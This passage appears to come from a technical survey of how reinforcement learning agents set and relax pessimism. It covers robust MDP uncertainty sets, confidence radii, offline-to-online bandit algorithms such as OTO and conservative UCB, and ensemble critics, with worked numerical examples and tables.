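For a general uncertainty set, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst return of one given policy can be NP-hard. Most methods therefore assume that the set is rectangular, which lets an adversary choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Value iteration then works almost as usual, but the assumption can make the agent much more pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tries one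 action at random and remembers the result is guaranteed an average return of 4.29, while the best policy without memory is guaranteed 2.37. If the adversary may choose separately for each action, both actions can lead to the bad state, and the guaranteed return is zero.

### One backup at two radii

Suppose an action can lead to state A, B or C, and the agent currently values these at 2, 1 and 0. In ten trials, it reached A three times, B twice and C five times. These counts come from an example in Petrik and Russell's *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019). The uncertainty set contains every model within a given L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of the observed frequencies. Moving 0.1 of probability from one state to another changes two probabilities by 0.1 each, so it uses up 0.2 of the allowed distance.

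The adversary takes probability from the most valuable state first and gives it to the least valuable.

| Next state | Value | Observed frequency | Worst case, radius 0.2 | Worst case, radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average value | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the action is worth 0.72 by plain averages, 0.54 at radius 0.2 and 0.09 at radius 0.8. If a safe action is worth 0.50, the agent chooses the uncertain action at radius 0.2 and the safe one at radius 0.8. A full robust solution repeats this calculation for every state and action until the values converge.

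### Setting the radius from data

The usual radius for an action with n observations, in a problem with S states and A actions, is

√( (2/n) · ln(S·A·2^S / δ) ),

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the sets misses the true probabilities. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of states. There are 2^S groups, and the bound has to hold for all of them and for every state and action.

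The radius grows roughly with the square root of S because 2^S appears inside a logarithm. The number of observations needed per action therefore grows in proportion to S. There are also more states to observe, so Petrik and Russell conclude that the whole dataset must grow about quadratically with S. The table gives the radius for four actions and δ = 5%. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so a radius of 2 or more excludes no distributions.

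| Observations per action | 5 states | 50 states | 500 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | excludes nothing | excludes nothing |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.93 | excludes nothing |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.085 |

Even a small radius can greatly reduce the robust value over a long horizon. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 in a 50-state problem has found an action that earns 1 per step and has always kept it in the same good state. Based on observed averages, the action is worth 100. At every step, the adversary can shift probability equal to half the radius to a dead end where the agent earns nothing. The robust value is about 6 after 1,000 observations, 18 after 10,000, and 41 after 100,000. It takes about 17 million observations to reach 90.

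Most of that caution is an artefact of the bound. An outcome that has never occurred in thousands of trials must be rare, but Hoeffding's inequality does not use this fact. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes an alternative that gives each transition probability its own exact binomial confidence interval. If an outcome has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of its interval falls as 1/n. At the same overall confidence, the agent in the example would need about 11,500 observations, instead of 17 million, to reach 90. An action with no data keeps the full range of possible distributions.

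The same paper deals with large state spaces by splitting the state into variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states, but each variable has only two possible next values, so the agent can build a small uncertainty set for each variable and combine the sets. This works only if each variable depends on only a few others, as the designer has assumed.

Petrik and Russell used a cruder fix in their experiments, making the Hoeffding sets less conservative by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. In the dead-end example, this would raise the value to 100 after a single observation and remove all protection against a trap the agent hasn't encountered yet.

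### Sets that need not contain the true model

The 2^S term comes from requiring a stronger guarantee than the agent needs. A set that contains the true model gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every assignment of values to states, but the agent uses only one policy and one list of values. Petrik and Russell prove that the final bound is valid under a weaker condition: in each state, the worst-case average of the agent's robust values must be no higher than their true average.

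This is easiest to exploit with a Bayesian model. Given the data, the agent's values are fixed and only the true model is uncertain, so the agent can compute a low quantile of the average value from the posterior. With a Hoeffding bound, the agent can't treat the values as fixed, for the reason given under pessimistic value iteration, so the bound has to hold for every list of values the agent might have computed.

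The three-state example gives an idea of the saving. With a uniform prior and 90% confidence for this one action, the ten observations lead to very different low ends:

| How the agent builds the set | Radius | Lowest average value |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding L1 bound | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Smallest L1 ball holding 90% of the posterior | about 0.5 | about 0.35 |
| Just enough for the values 2, 1 and 0 | 0 | about 0.55 |

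The last set has a radius of zero because one pessimistic model is enough, and it can be any model under which the action is worth 0.55. This model is almost certainly not the true one, but the bound fails in only 10% of cases. For one list of values, this method is equivalent to the quantile backup in the previous section.

The difficulty is circular: the agent's values depend on the set, and the best set depends on the values. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, goes round the loop until the two agree:

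1. Start with a guess at the values.
2. For each state and action, find the quantile of the average value that is low enough to hold across all states and actions together.
3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every list of values collected so far, at least one model at or below that quantile.
4. Solve the robust MDP. If the bound is not valid for the new values, add them to the list and repeat.

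Suppose the list contains both the values (2, 1, 0) and the values (0, 0, 1), which reward opposite outcomes. No single model is pessimistic for both, so the ball needs a radius of about 0.16, which is still about a third of the radius of the Bayesian ball in the table. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, but the agent can stop it and use the ordinary Bayesian set wherever the check still fails.

Petrik and Russell tested this on a single action with five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets of each size and a 95% confidence target. The Hoeffding and ordinary Bayesian bounds never failed, which means they were wider than necessary. RSVF failed in about 5% of cases, as intended, and gave the tightest bounds. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), a shorter version of the work, used an invasive species control problem, and RSVF's bounds were tighter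 than the ordinary Bayesian ones by almost a factor of two.

On full MDPs, however, none of the robust methods ever failed, so RSVF was still too cautious. Russel and Petrik attribute this to splitting the error allowance across all states, using rectangular sets, and building each set approximately. RSVF's advantage also depends on the prior. In the single-action tests, the true model was drawn from the prior the agent used. A wrong prior would weaken the guarantee, as it would for any posterior quantile.

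### Intervals that move with the data

RSVF works on a fixed dataset. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that keeps collecting data and may have to stop at any time. It explores with the policy that is best under the most favourable model in its set, and returns the robust policy when asked for a result. Because it explores optimistically, its pessimism doesn't stop it from gathering the evidence that would end its caution.

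The agent knows which transitions are possible and keeps an interval for the probability of each. Suilen and colleagues compare two ways of updating the intervals. PAC intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, so their width falls as 1/√N after N observations. Linearly updating intervals treat each end of the current interval as if it rested on a number of imaginary observations, called its strength, and average it with the new data:

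new end = (strength × old end + occurrences) / (strength + N).

The strength starts as a range from 5 to 10 and grows by N at each update. If the data agree with the current intervals, the agent uses the higher strength. If an observed frequency falls outside its interval, the agent uses the lower one, so the interval moves further towards the data and can widen.

With this rule, the width of an interval falls as 1/N as long as the data are consistent with the interval, which is too fast for a penalty, for the reasons given in the section on rates. The table shows the effect when the transition's true probability is 0.5, the interval starts at almost the full range, and there is a single update. The PAC column allows a 1% error for this transition alone.

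| Observations | PAC width | Linear width | Linear interval contains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | over 99% of the time |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 7% |

Suilen and colleagues cite Walter and Augustin for the result that the linear intervals converge to the true probabilities if the environment stays the same, but don't claim that the intervals contain those probabilities while converging.

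In practice the linear intervals did well. The experiments used six environments and repeated each run 100 times:

- a chain of 30 states, where each move either advances the agent or sends it back to the start;
- a simplified aircraft-avoidance problem;
- a slippery ten-by-ten grid with traps;
- a bandit with 99 arms;
- a betting game of six rounds, in one version with an 80% chance of winning each bet and in another with 20%.

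The comparison also included plain point estimates and intervals from UCRL2, an optimistic learning algorithm. In all six environments, the agent with linear intervals was the first to find an optimal policy, although PAC intervals were about as good on the chain and the grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. Its intervals widen with the number of states, and on the chain, after 100,000 steps, an action needs about 7,500 observations before its margin falls below 1.

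Early data can mislead any of the methods. On the chain, the agents with linear and PAC intervals picked wrong actions after about five trajectories and needed about 100 to recover. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and recovered only after 100,000. In the unfavourable betting game, only the agent with point estimates made bad bets, and it took almost 10,000 trajectories to stop. The robust agents were right from the start because the cautious policy, refusing to bet, is also the best one in this game.

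The robust policies generally did at least as well as the agent predicted, while policies based on point estimates often did worse than predicted. This was true of the robust policies even with linear intervals, which often miss the true probability, probably because the adversary takes the bad end of every interval at once. The margins then compound along a plan, as they do when an agent takes a low quantile at every step. That protection would be weak in a problem where the outcome depends on one or two transitions.

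Suilen and colleagues then swapped the chain's probabilities partway through learning, after between 100 and 100,000 trajectories, which reversed the best action. For this test they capped the strength, which limits how much weight old data can carry. Suppose 10,000 observations put the chance of advancing at 0.95, and the true chance then drops to 0.05. After 100 more observations, an uncapped estimate is still about 0.94, while one with its strength capped at 100 has fallen to about 0.50.

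Only the linear intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with lower caps. The agent also had to take some random actions, or it might not have noticed the change. Suilen and colleagues left PAC intervals out of this test because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution.

### How much reliability to demand

All the radii so far assume a fixed chance of error, such as 5%. A designer might instead want the agent to become more reliable as its data grow. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, work out how this changes the best form of caution. They consider a single decision based on T independent observations with finitely many possible outcomes, and call a method best if it achieves the required reliability with the smallest safety margin when T is large.

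The answer depends on how the permitted chance of failure shrinks with T.

- If it shrinks more slowly than exponentially, for example as 1/T, the best method subtracts a variance penalty of √(2a·v/T), where v is the observed variance and a is the logarithm of one over the permitted chance of failure. The penalty goes to zero.
- If it shrinks as e^(−rT), the best method takes the worst case over a set of fixed radius r, measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart). The set never shrinks.
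- If it shrinks faster than exponentially, the best method assumes the worst possible outcome and ignores the data.

Bennouna and Van Parys state these results for costs, but the results also apply to rewards. The next table applies them to the new action from the earlier worked example, which gives a reward of 0 or 1 and averages 0.60 throughout. Each entry is the value a pessimistic agent would give the action.

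| Observations T | Permitted failure 1/T | Permitted failure e^(−0.01T) | Permitted failure e^(−T²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0 |

With the 1/T demand, the agent starts to prefer the new action to a safe one worth 0.50 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 observations, and the new action's value keeps rising towards 0.60. With the exponential demand, the agent accepts the new action early, because this demand allows a 37% chance of failure at T = 100. But the agent will never prefer the new action to a safe one worth 0.55, no matter how many observations it has.

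The probability of a misleadingly high average falls exponentially with the number of trials. An action with a true value of 0.50 will average 0.60 over T trials with probability roughly e^(−0.02T). If an agent must be wrong less often than that, it has to allow for such luck even after a million trials, so its valuation of an action that averages 0.60 stays below 0.50 permanently. If the permitted failure probability is e^(−T²), even a perfect record is not enough evidence. An action that succeeds only once in a thousand trials on average could succeed every time with probability 0.001^T, which for large T is far more than e^(−T²), so the agent can't rule out a success rate that low.

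The first regime is the useful one for a designer because the agent can tighten its level of pessimism from 5% to 1% to one in a million as evidence accumulates, and the penalty still vanishes, provided the level doesn't tighten exponentially. The results apply to a single decision with large T, so they don't establish which margin is best after 50 observations or in a long sequence of choices.

### Two reasons for a radius

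An uncertainty set should shrink to a single model only if the data come from the environment where the agent will act. Often they come from a different one, as when a robot learns in a simulator whose friction is slightly wrong, or a hospital uses records from another hospital's patients. More data of the same kind will then give a better estimate of the wrong model.

Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, separates the two problems. The agent estimates the distribution of random disturbances from N samples and guards against every distribution within some radius of the estimate. If the samples come from the true environment and the radius goes to zero as N grows, the robust policy's value converges to the best possible value. If the samples come from a substitute environment, the loss in the true one is, with high probability, at most

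(a term that depends on the radius + the distance between the two environments) × a constant.

More data allow a smaller radius, which removes the first term, but they don't change the distance. The bound is useful mainly because it separates these two terms. With a discount factor of 0.9, the constant is at least 1,000 times the largest one-step cost, while no policy can lose more than 10 times that cost. The bound is therefore informative only if the two terms sum to less than 0.01.

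Ramani also shows that the statistical radius may fall slowly when disturbances are continuous. One common measure of the radius is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If each disturbance consists of m numbers, with m at least 3, the radius needed to contain the true distribution at a fixed confidence falls as N^(−1/m). Halving it takes 8 times as much data for m = 3 and 64 times as much for m = 6.

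Planning without a radius also has a drawback, because the agent can underestimate its policy's true cost. Ramani constructs a small problem in which an agent plans with the observed frequencies alone. With any odd number of samples, the agent's estimate is at least as high as the true cost only half the time, and no sample size raises that above 75%. The robust estimate is an upper bound on the true cost at whatever confidence the designer chose.

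Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning has a different aim and keeps the radius fixed. There, as Ramani describes it, the designer decides in advance how far the real world might differ from the training environment, and data only improve the estimate of the set's centre. A designer who faces both problems can add the two radii. If the simulator is within 0.2 of the real world in L1 distance, and the estimate is within some statistical radius of the simulator, then the estimate is within the sum of the two of the real world. For the three-state example, at 90% confidence and with the observed frequencies unchanged, this gives:

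| Observations | Statistical radius | Lowest average value, statistical radius only | Lowest average value, with 0.2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.296 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the agent uses only the statistical radius, it eventually becomes fully confident in the simulator. If it used only a fixed radius, a radius of 0.2 would make it too bold at the start, while one large enough to cover the early uncertainty would make it permanently too cautious.

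The 0.2 has to come from engineering knowledge, trials on the real system, or some other source outside the simulator. Ramani points to recent work, motivated by robotics, in which an agent explores the real environment briefly and adjusts its policy. Under certain assumptions about the transitions, this reduces the error below the distance between the two environments, which is generally impossible without those assumptions.

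## Moving from pessimism to optimism in bandits

An agent is better off pessimistic when it has little time left to act and optimistic when it has a lot. Sentenac and colleagues study a bandit agent that starts with logged data and may not know how long it will run. They look for an algorithm that does nearly as well as the better of the pessimistic LCB rule and the optimistic UCB rule, however long the agent runs.

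### Where each rule goes wrong

Suppose the logged data contain 1,000 trials of arm A and 10 of arm B, and both arms average 0.50. With δ = 5%, the Hoeffding penalty, widened to cover two arms, gives a range of 0.46 to 0.54 for A and 0.07 to 0.93 for B.

The LCB rule picks A in every round because playing A doesn't change B's range. If B is really worth 0.70, the agent loses 2,000 units over 10,000 rounds.

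The UCB rule picks B. If B's true value is 0.30, and its rewards arrive in that proportion, B's upper bound stays above A's for the first 37 rounds, so in a run of 37 rounds the rule would pick only the worse arm. In a long run this hardly matters, because the rule permanently stops picking B after about 55 trials of it, at a total loss of 11 units.

### Regret against two benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues had shown that worst-case regret against the best arm doesn't distinguish the two rules on a fixed dataset, so Sentenac and colleagues add a second benchmark, the logging policy. Regret against it is the reward the agent loses compared with choosing arms in the same proportions as the data. The logging policy is often the one already in use, so the people using it will want any replacement to do at least as well.

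The table applies their worst-case formulas, without constants and logarithms, to a dataset of m = 10,000 observations of ten arms, with 9,100 of one arm and 100 of each of the others. Where the known lower and upper limits differ, the table shows both.

| Benchmark and rule | T = 1 | T = m = 10,000 | T = 100m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm, UCB | 0.10 | 316 | 3,160 |
| Best arm, LCB | 0.10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
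| Logging policy, UCB | 0.10 | 164–316 | 0–3,160 |
| Logging policy, LCB | 0.001–0.019 | 10–185 | 1,000–18,500 |

Measured against the best arm, the LCB rule's regret is T divided by the square root of the smallest count, because the best arm may be the one with the least data. The UCB rule's regret starts at the same figure but eventually grows only as √(KT), where K is the number of arms. Measured against the logging policy, the LCB rule does at least five times better than the UCB rule in a single round. But its regret grows in proportion to T, and from about ten million rounds the UCB rule does better on this benchmark too.

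All this depends on the data being uneven. With 1,000 observations of each arm, the UCB rule does at least as well on both benchmarks at every length, so there is no need to balance optimism with pessimism.

### The budget algorithm

The algorithm, OTO (short for offline-to-online), works out in each round which arm each rule would pick. It plays the UCB arm if it can afford the possible loss, and the LCB arm otherwise. In detail:

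1. It computes β, which is twice the average penalty on the logged actions, weighted by how often each appears. In the two-arm example β is 0.094.
2. It sets a safe benchmark, γ, equal to the highest initial lower bound minus αβ, where α is a setting the designer chooses. With α = 0.2, γ is 0.457 − 0.019 = 0.438.
3. In each round t, it computes an exploration budget with three parts:
   - for every past round in which it played the UCB arm, that arm's current lower bound minus γ;
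   - the lower bound of the present UCB arm minus γ;
   - αβ for every past round in which it played the LCB arm, and for every round still to come after this one.
4. If the budget is positive it plays the UCB arm, and otherwise the LCB arm.

The choice of β ties the benchmark to the logging policy. If the ranges hold, each arm's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true mean. The highest lower bound is at least the weighted average of the lower bounds, so it is at most β below the logging policy's mean reward. Every LCB round then earns at least αβ more than γ on average, so the third part counts αβ for each one.

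The next table follows the two-arm example for runs of different lengths, with B's rewards arriving in exact proportion to its true mean.

| Rounds T | Budget in round 1 | If B is worth 0.30 | If B is worth 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.01 | never tries B | never tries B |
| 50 | 0.55 | tries B twice, then keeps to A | tries B twice, then keeps to A |
| 200 | 3.36 | tries B 10 times, then keeps to A | keeps to B |
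| 1,000 | 18.3 | tries B about 40 times, as UCB would | keeps to B |

With 20 rounds or fewer, the agent behaves like a pure pessimist. With 96 or more, it has enough budget to discover that B is good. After 31 trials, B's lower bound is above γ, and further trials of B add to the budget. Once the agent exhausts its budget in a run of known length, it stays with A until the end in this example, because each LCB round adds one past round and leaves one fewer to come.

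If the agent doesn't know T, it first guesses two rounds and doubles its guess whenever the number of rounds exceeds it. The designer also lowers δ over time, as δ_0/t². If we hold δ at 5% for simplicity, the agent in the example first tries B in round 17, when its guess rises from 16 to 32. It tries B a few more times after round 33. If B is worth 0.70, the agent switches to it permanently in round 65.

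A larger α lowers the benchmark and raises the credit for each safe round, so the agent acts more like UCB. At α = 0, the budget is never positive, so the agent always follows the LCB rule.

### Guarantees and tests

By the end of a run of known length T, OTO's regret against the logging policy is at most T(1 + α)β, with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ. The LCB rule's own bound is about Tβ. If T is unknown, the factor is 1 + 2α. Against the best arm, the regret is at most about what the UCB rule guarantees, plus

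12K ln(K/δ) / (αβ).

The budget adds this term, which grows only logarithmically with T. Halving α halves the extra loss allowed relative to the logging policy and doubles the term.

The probability of failure includes a factor of T, so a meaningful guarantee needs a much smaller δ than the 5% in the example. With δ = 1/T² and α = 1, the extra term for the ten-arm dataset is about 21,000 at T = 10,000, more than twice the most any agent could lose in that many rounds. At a million rounds it is about 25,000, or 0.025 per round. The bound therefore supports OTO for long runs, while the evidence for shorter runs comes from experiments.

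Sentenac and colleagues simulated runs of 200 and 2,000 rounds with 20 arms. Ten arms had 200 logged observations each, and the other ten had none. The logged arms were all worth 0.50. In one version, the unlogged arms were all worth 0.25, and the LCB rule had no regret because every arm it considered was tied for best. In the other version, one unlogged arm was worth 0.75. The LCB rule still did better than UCB over 200 rounds, but over 2,000 rounds its regret was about 500 and UCB did much better. OTO began by exploring in all four cases. In three of them it ran out of budget and switched to the LCB arm, but it never switched in the 2,000-round run with the better unlogged arm. When OTO didn't know the run's length, it had more regret in that case because it kept returning to the LCB arm while its guesses of the length were too short.

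They also simulated a company choosing between eight models that predict clicks on advertisements, using records from the advertising firm Avazu. One of the models had chosen the ads in the log. It had the worst prediction error of the eight on held-out data from that log, but on unbiased data it was second best. Choosing a model by its error on the logged test data gave consistently poor results.

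The bandit algorithms instead tried the models on simulated traffic. When one of the new models was better than the one already running, LCB earned more than UCB over 3,000 rounds but less over 300,000. OTO came close to the better rule in each case when α was 0.3 or 1, but behaved like UCB when α was 5. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 gave the best results across the experiments.

### Conservative bandits

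OTO adapts an idea from Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016). *Conservative Bandits* describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any point. The company's total expected reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t for every t, where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is the tolerated fraction of loss, 10% in this example.

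The allowance for losses is therefore αμ₀t. If the default is worth 0.50, each round adds 0.05 to it. The table compares the allowance with √(Kt), the rough size of UCB's regret, for four alternatives to the default.

| Rounds t | Allowance | UCB's regret, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 632 |

The allowance grows in proportion to time, while the reward lost to exploring grows more slowly, so the constraint restricts the agent early on and has little effect later.

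The agent doesn't know the true value of what it has tried, so the Conservative UCB algorithm counts each alternative at its lower confidence bound. That bound is zero for an untried alternative, so the agent must play the default nine times before its first experiment, and at first it can experiment in only one round out of ten. As an alternative's lower bound rises, trying it uses less of the budget, and once the bound reaches 0.45, trying it uses none.

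A simpler plan is to build the whole budget first and then run UCB without restriction. In this example, that means playing the default for about 4,000 rounds in a run of 10,000, or about 40,000 in a run of a million. Conservative UCB mixes building the budget with exploring, so the constraint adds regret of only about K/(αμ₀), which is 80 here, times a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that added regret of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run. In their simulations with a 10% tolerance, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

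They also note that when the budget is too small for the agent to explore, it may play the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the default. This adds at least as much to the budget. Sentenac and colleagues build their algorithm around that arm, since in their problem the agent has no default of known value.

### What relaxes the caution

In Song and colleagues' schedule, the agent becomes less pessimistic as the number of periods grows, and a count-based penalty shrinks with each trial. A budget also depends on results. In the 200-round example, an agent that has tried B ten times stops or continues depending on the rewards from B, even at the same round. The penalties still shrink with the counts, at a fixed level, and the budget only determines whether the agent acts on the low or the high end of the range.

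An agent that plays the default for 1,000 rounds has earned exactly what the default earns. It has reward "in the bank" only because someone decided that a 10% loss was tolerable and the agent hasn't yet lost that much. How quickly the agent's caution fades therefore depends on α, the tolerated loss, which can't be learned from the data.

OTO's exploration budget also counts safe rounds it hasn't played yet. This lets it explore at the start, when there is most time to use what it learns, whereas Song and colleagues' agent is most optimistic near the end. But those safe rounds may never happen. If someone stops a run of planned length T at round t, the argument behind the guarantee allows a further loss of αβ for each round not played. Wu and colleagues' constraint avoids this problem because it applies at every round.

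Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, present LinOtO, an algorithm for bandits in which an action's average reward is linear in known features. LinOtO leaves out the credit, so the agent has to build up its budget before it can explore. Under the same budget rule, the agent in the two-arm example would play A for about 20 rounds before trying B, even in a run of a million rounds.

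LinOtO's regret against the best action grows as the square root of the length of the run when the data cover the features poorly, and its average loss per round against the logged mean shrinks as 1/√m. In simulations with 100 actions and 20 features, it stayed close to the pessimistic rule at first and later explored as well as the optimistic one. But with the 100 logged samples used in those tests, the theoretical limit on the gap between the safe action and the logged mean is about 16, while mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. Lowering that limit to 1 would take about 25,000 samples. Chandak and colleagues also assume that the logged counts were fixed in advance, so the results don't cover data from a logging policy that was itself learning.

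### Losses a budget can't repay

A budget lets earlier gains offset later losses. After 10,000 rounds of the default, the website company's agent has saved 500 units, and the constraint would allow it more than 1,100 consecutive rounds that earn nothing. The company may be able to tolerate that, but a hospital can't offset harm to one patient with the good results of earlier ones.

In an MDP, conservative exploration has the further difficulty that a bad action can leave the agent in a bad state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline policy may then not rebuild the budget at once, because the baseline starts from wherever exploration ended. A policy's long-run average reward is also a poor predictor of its near-term reward from that state. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*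 (2023) studies a stricter rule in which the agent must stay close to the baseline in every episode, so savings from earlier episodes can't offset a bad one.

### Rewards known only by comparison

The agent also needs rewards it can add up. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended the budget to problems where the available actions change from round to round, such as choosing content for different users, but it still required numerical rewards. People often report only which of two options they prefer, as in much of the feedback developers use to train language models.

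*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that the usual safety test can fail badly when feedback consists of comparisons between options. The agent can learn the difference between two options' values this way, but no number of comparisons will tell it their overall level. A lower bound on the agent's total value can therefore stay loose forever, so the agent keeps falling back on the baseline and its regret grows in proportion to time. This can happen even if the agent knows the baseline's exact value.

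Their solution scores each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences. The constraint then applies to the better option in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline satisfies it. The agent can therefore choose the other option for what the comparison will reveal. Comparing the baseline with itself would teach the agent nothing, since the result would be a coin toss. Unlike the pessimist that keeps pulling arm A, this agent goes on learning about the alternatives while being cautious. In simulations, Deb and colleagues' algorithms met the constraint in every round, while versions that did not enforce it violated it early on in nearly all settings.

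### Logged data from a different environment

OTO assumes that each arm's rewards follow the same distribution online as in the log. Suppose arm A's true value has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30 since the log was collected. The algorithm's lower bounds can rise but never fall, so A keeps its lower bound of 0.457 however low its rewards are now. The agent keeps treating A as safe and adds to its budget each time it plays A at a loss.

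The agent can't solve this through better use of the data alone. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) compares two environments with identical logs, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. Arm 1 is still better in the first environment, but arm 2 is now better in the second. To benefit from the log in the first environment, an agent has to try arm 2 less often than plain UCB would. It then tries arm 2 too rarely to notice the change in the second environment, where it does worse than plain UCB. This holds even if the log is infinitely long.

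The agent therefore needs outside knowledge of how far each arm's mean may have moved. Given a limit V on that change, Cheung and Lyu's algorithm computes one upper bound from online data alone and another from all the data, allowing for V. It then uses the lower of the two. If an arm has 1,000 logged trials, V is 0.1, the logarithmic factor is 8, and the logged and online averages agree, the logged data tighten the bound until the agent has about 600 online trials. After that, the agent does better to ignore the logged data. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes the same kind of limit and calls it information-theoretically necessary.

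In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, Zhang and Sinclair (2026) extend this approach to MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their agent keeps one estimate from online data and one from all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable. Its guarantee is never worse than that of learning online from scratch, and is better if the log has good coverage or the environment has changed little. They also question whether the offline phase should be pessimistic at all. When the environment has changed, the best policy in the log may now be poor, and their analysis and simulations favour using the offline phase to make the estimates as accurate as possible.

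Even without any change, data that suit a pessimistic agent may do little to help one that explores. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) considers a log from an optimal policy that never overlaps with worse ones. The log doesn't improve the online agent's regret bound, because the agent doesn't know the policy was optimal and has to test the alternatives itself. If the log covers the worse policies well and is 99 times as long as the online run, the bound is a tenth of its size without a log.

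*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a deep reinforcement learning method that chooses between pessimism and optimism once the agent is online. The method trains a pool of policies, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, on the logged data, and a bandit algorithm picks one at each step based on the current state. In the experiment that motivated the method, the most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, while the most optimistic did best when the task's dynamics and rewards had changed.

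## Setting and adjusting pessimism in deep reinforcement learning

When states never repeat, an agent can't scale its pessimism by dividing by the number of visits to each state. Pseudo-counts can replace visit counts, but designers more often train several neural networks to estimate the same value and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. This makes it harder to control how quickly pessimism fades, because disagreement depends on the training method as well as the amount of data.

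### Disagreement in place of a count

In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. The critic learns from single transitions. Its target for an action is the reward that followed plus its own discounted estimate of the next state's value, so an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it. The actor makes this worse because it is trained to favor actions with high estimates, many of which are overestimates.

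A pessimistic agent has several critics that start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, the critics end up with similar estimates. Where data are scarce, the starting weights still matter and the estimates differ. The agent values an action at

mean of the critics − λ × spread of the critics,

where the spread is the standard deviation and λ is a setting the designer chooses. Many agents have just two critics and use the lower estimate, which amounts to λ = 1. If the critics give 10 and 8, the mean is 9, the spread is 1 and the lower estimate is 8.

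Disagreement among critics can correctly rank actions by uncertainty. In a bandit example in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the spread of an ensemble's estimates was about ten times as large for the arm missing from its training data. But unlike a Hoeffding penalty, the spread has no stated chance of error, so λ = 1 doesn't correspond to any particular level of pessimism. The critics can also agree on a wrong estimate, since they usually share an architecture and training data.

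In 2022, most ensemble methods computed one pessimistic target for each transition and trained every critic on it. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that this can turn the penalty into a bonus.

Suppose each critic is a straight line through two data points, at positions 1 and 2, and the agent needs a value at position 3. The line's prediction there is twice the second value minus the first. Two critics have the same second value, 5, but their first values are 4 and 6. With separate targets, they predict 6 and 4 at position 3, so the mean is 5, the spread is 1 and the low estimate is 4. With a shared pessimistic target, both critics learn that the first value is 4 and predict 6 at position 3, so the supposed lower bound is higher than the original mean of 5.

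Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that very wide networks can behave in the same way. They also ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics, using 60 numbers to describe each state and action and only 25 transitions per dataset. The shared-target method produced a bonus in 221 simulations. Such small datasets make the fault likely, so the figure doesn't indicate how often it occurs in practice.

One method gives every critic its own network and targets. On difficult maze tasks, it beat well-tuned competing methods by a wide margin. Ensembles that approximate separate networks with less computation did not match it on those tasks, so a reliable spread among the critics' estimates requires more computation.

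### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need an ensemble. As Upadhyay (2026) describes it in *UNIQ*, it adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises the values of actions in it. A simplified version of the loss is

prediction error + α × (average value of random actions − average value of logged actions).

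The original uses a smooth maximum in place of the first average, so it pushes hardest on the actions with the highest estimates.

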